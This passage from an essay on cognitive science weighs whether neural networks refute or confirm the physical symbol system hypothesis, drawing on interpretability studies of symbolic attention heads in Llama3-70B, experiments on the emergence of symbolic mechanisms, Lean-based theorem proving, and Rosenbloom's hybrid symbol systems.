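Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from randomly chosen words, then the start of a third to complete. The pattern was either ABA or ABB. In an ABA problem, for instance, the model might see "lamp fig lamp", "oak tin oak" and "rope gum", and should answer "rope". Associations between the words don't help, because the words are random. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.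 Psychologists had earlier used such patterns to argue that infants process symbols.

Yang and colleagues traced the computation to three kinds of attention head, components that select which earlier parts of the text influence the current one.

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words of an example and represent each by its role, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
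3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

To test this, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. They copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into the other and measured whether the model's answer shifted towards the other rule. It did, so these heads carried the role and not only the word. When they then switched heads off, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect.

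Yang and colleagues compare the retrieval heads to a program that follows a pointer to the data stored at an address. List processing did this in 1956, and Newell and Simon regarded the operation as the origin of designation, but nobody programmed it into the model. The resemblance is imperfect because the roles are only approximately abstract. The heads' output keeps traces of the particular words, whereas a Logic Theorist formula has no such traces, because the program treats p the same way whatever p stands for. The study also covers only one very simple task, chosen because it seems to require variables, and a model might use quite different mechanisms for other tasks, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

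Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on patterns of made-up tokens, with one example before each question. Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama study, so this is a continuation of that work and not an independent check. After training, they took the average difference between the network's activity for ABA and for ABB and added it to the activity at the third token of the example, without changing the tokens. If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, this should make it answer by the opposite rule. They call the proportion of answers that switch the flip rate.

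The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

- With 200 distinct training examples it was near zero, and with 100,000 it was 100 per cent.
- With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules it was 5 per cent, and with ten rules it was 95 per cent.
- When every token could take either role in training, it was 98 per cent. When each token always had the same role, it was near zero.

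The networks in the last comparison answered almost perfectly on test questions that resembled their training, whatever their flip rate. So a network can do well on such questions with a shortcut, by learning which tokens usually go where. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the tokens, networks that had learned fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while networks with a much larger vocabulary passed. Some networks with small vocabularies began with a shortcut and developed the symbol-like mechanism only after much longer training.

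The design of the network mattered much less. Language models are transformers, which are built around attention, but a plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. This counts against the view that a mind needs symbols built into its architecture, at least for patterns like these. It fits better with the weaker claim that a system has to acquire something like symbols to cope with enough variety.

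Even a flip rate of 100 per cent does not show that a network is a symbol system, because the basic task only requires it to represent which of two rules applies, and one switch can do that. Li and Webb found similar effects in a second task with pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", after which "Bob" should lead to "tall". But Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, argue that symbolic thought requires more. A neural system must be able to bind things to roles temporarily, as in larger-than(lion, monkey), without changing how it represents the lion. It must also join several such bindings into one relation and match one set of relations to another. They support this with 17 simulations of systems with and without these abilities. A house cat needs only the first ability to see which shelves it can walk on, while someone applying "force equals mass times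 acceleration" to a sledge needs all three.

### Symbols in the problem or in the head

For decades, the best evidence that people think in symbols was their ability to recombine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that these abilities are no longer a reason to think that people use symbols, because neural networks now behave in much the same way. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.

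Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which describes its procedures and representations. For example, the aerodynamics of lift explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. In their view, grammar and logic may correctly describe the problem a speaker solves, while something more like a neural network solves it. They add that networks acquired their abilities by training on language, mathematics and computer code, all produced by symbolic systems.

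This compromise does not rescue the 1976 hypothesis, because Newell and Simon were making a claim about how intelligent machines work, namely that they have a particular architecture. But the loss of an argument for symbols is not evidence against them. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Webb, allow that a network might produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system, and the Llama study is a small piece of evidence that one does. Griffiths and colleagues also concede that networks remain less systematic than people. A misspelling or a change of capital letters can alter which requests a model will carry out, and models need trillions of words where a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

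Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject the comparison between language models and people. They argue that human language builds hierarchical structures, while the models calculate probabilities over strings of words. Part of their evidence comes from impossible languages, whose rules depend on word order in ways that no human language allows. Brain scans suggest that people process such rules differently from real grammar, whereas two recent studies found that models did not distinguish ordinary English from English written backwards. Bolhuis and colleagues also object that a well-known study supporting the opposing view got its largest effect from sentences with randomly shuffled words, which are not a language.

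If they are right, a language model is poor evidence about how people think, which would protect the part of the case for necessity that rests on human psychology. But the hypothesis covers every generally intelligent system, human or not, so a machine that achieved general intelligence in a completely different way from people would be a more damaging counterexample than one that imitated them.

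### Proofs in Lean

Neural networks now produce their most impressive symbolic work in mathematics. Lean is a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The first theorem that the Logic Theorist proved on a machine was that if p implies "not p", then p is false. The complete proof in Lean is `fun h hp => h hp hp`. Here h is the assumption that p implies "not p", and hp is the assumption that p is true. Applying h to hp gives "not p", and applying that to hp gives a contradiction. Without the final hp, Lean rejects the proof.

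In 2024 AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann cite it as an example of formal reasoning learned through training. A year later, language models reached gold-medal level.

AlphaProof searches in the way Newell and Simon described, with a generator that proposes symbol structures and a test that accepts or rejects them. Their programs used hand-written rules of thumb to decide what to try next. AlphaProof uses a neural network, which does this far better, but its test is still a symbolic program. It is hard to see how AlphaProof could do without that test. If each step of an unchecked 1,000-step proof had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about 1 in 23,000.

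Neural networks that write proofs in Lean strongly support the sufficiency claim, because both the network and the program that checks its proofs run on digital computers. They also fit the argument that reasoning in many stages needs discrete units that can be checked and corrected. They support the necessity claim much less. Lean accepts only strings of symbols, so the form of a proof is little evidence of how the network produced it. Mathematics also suits symbolic programs better than tasks such as tidying a kitchen do.

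### Three readings

Networks have refuted the necessity claim only if some network is generally intelligent, including in real situations such as the kitchen, and is not a physical symbol system. A language model by itself does fail two of the five requirements, but so do people, who cannot hold an unlimited number of expressions in mind or call up a chosen group of neurons by naming it. If the requirements are applied that literally, the hypothesis was already false of human beings in 1976. A fair test has to be looser, and check whether the system depends on parts that it can combine freely and that stand for things.

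On that test, more results like those from Llama, on many tasks that are not about abstract patterns, would count against this reading. It would be supported if a network stayed competent across unfamiliar situations after researchers had switched off every symbol-like mechanism they could find.

The second reading follows Newell and Simon's own wording, that any generally intelligent system "will prove upon analysis" to be a symbol system. In its favour, it predicts that a generally intelligent network will develop its own variables, which few people expected. Li and Webb's shortcuts would count against it if large models turned out to get their general abilities from a great many of them, each good for one kind of situation, because the models would then be intelligent without being symbol systems. So far researchers have mostly looked for symbols in tasks that are hard to do without them,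 which favours this reading in the same way that puzzles and theorems favoured the early programs.

Rosenbloom tries to avoid the question, which he thinks nobody can resolve on present evidence. He reduces a symbol to an atom, which contains no smaller atoms and is distinct from other atoms. Symbols may combine with others or designate something, but they don't have to. A symbol that also carries a number affecting how the system processes it is a hybrid symbol. His hybrid symbol systems hypothesis is that "hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action."

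He illustrates it with a small network that takes in one word and puts out another. It has six input units, two middle layers of three units each and six output units. Each unit is a symbol, and its activation is the number attached to it. A connection is a structure made from two units, with its strength as the attached number, and it designates the process of multiplying the incoming activation by that strength. The six input units together designate a word. On this analysis a network is entirely a hybrid symbol system, so its successes support the new hypothesis.

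This describes the parts of a language model accurately, and it makes sense of a system that has discrete units and continuous values throughout. But it means that very little could count against the necessity claim. James Watt's governor also seems to qualify, because it has two distinct parts, the arms and the valve, each with a number that affects the other. Rosenbloom mentions only one possible exception, that intelligence might depend on quantum effects that hybrid systems cannot capture. Another would be an intelligent device with no separable parts, only a continuous medium.

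Rosenbloom also makes a narrower claim that is easier to test: hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for a cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery of a mind. The time-scale argument implies that purely symbolic machinery would be too slow at statistics, so a humanlike mind that did all its numerical work in symbolic steps and still kept up with a conversation would refute the claim. He leaves open whether such an architecture also needs classical symbols or whether a neural network can do without them.
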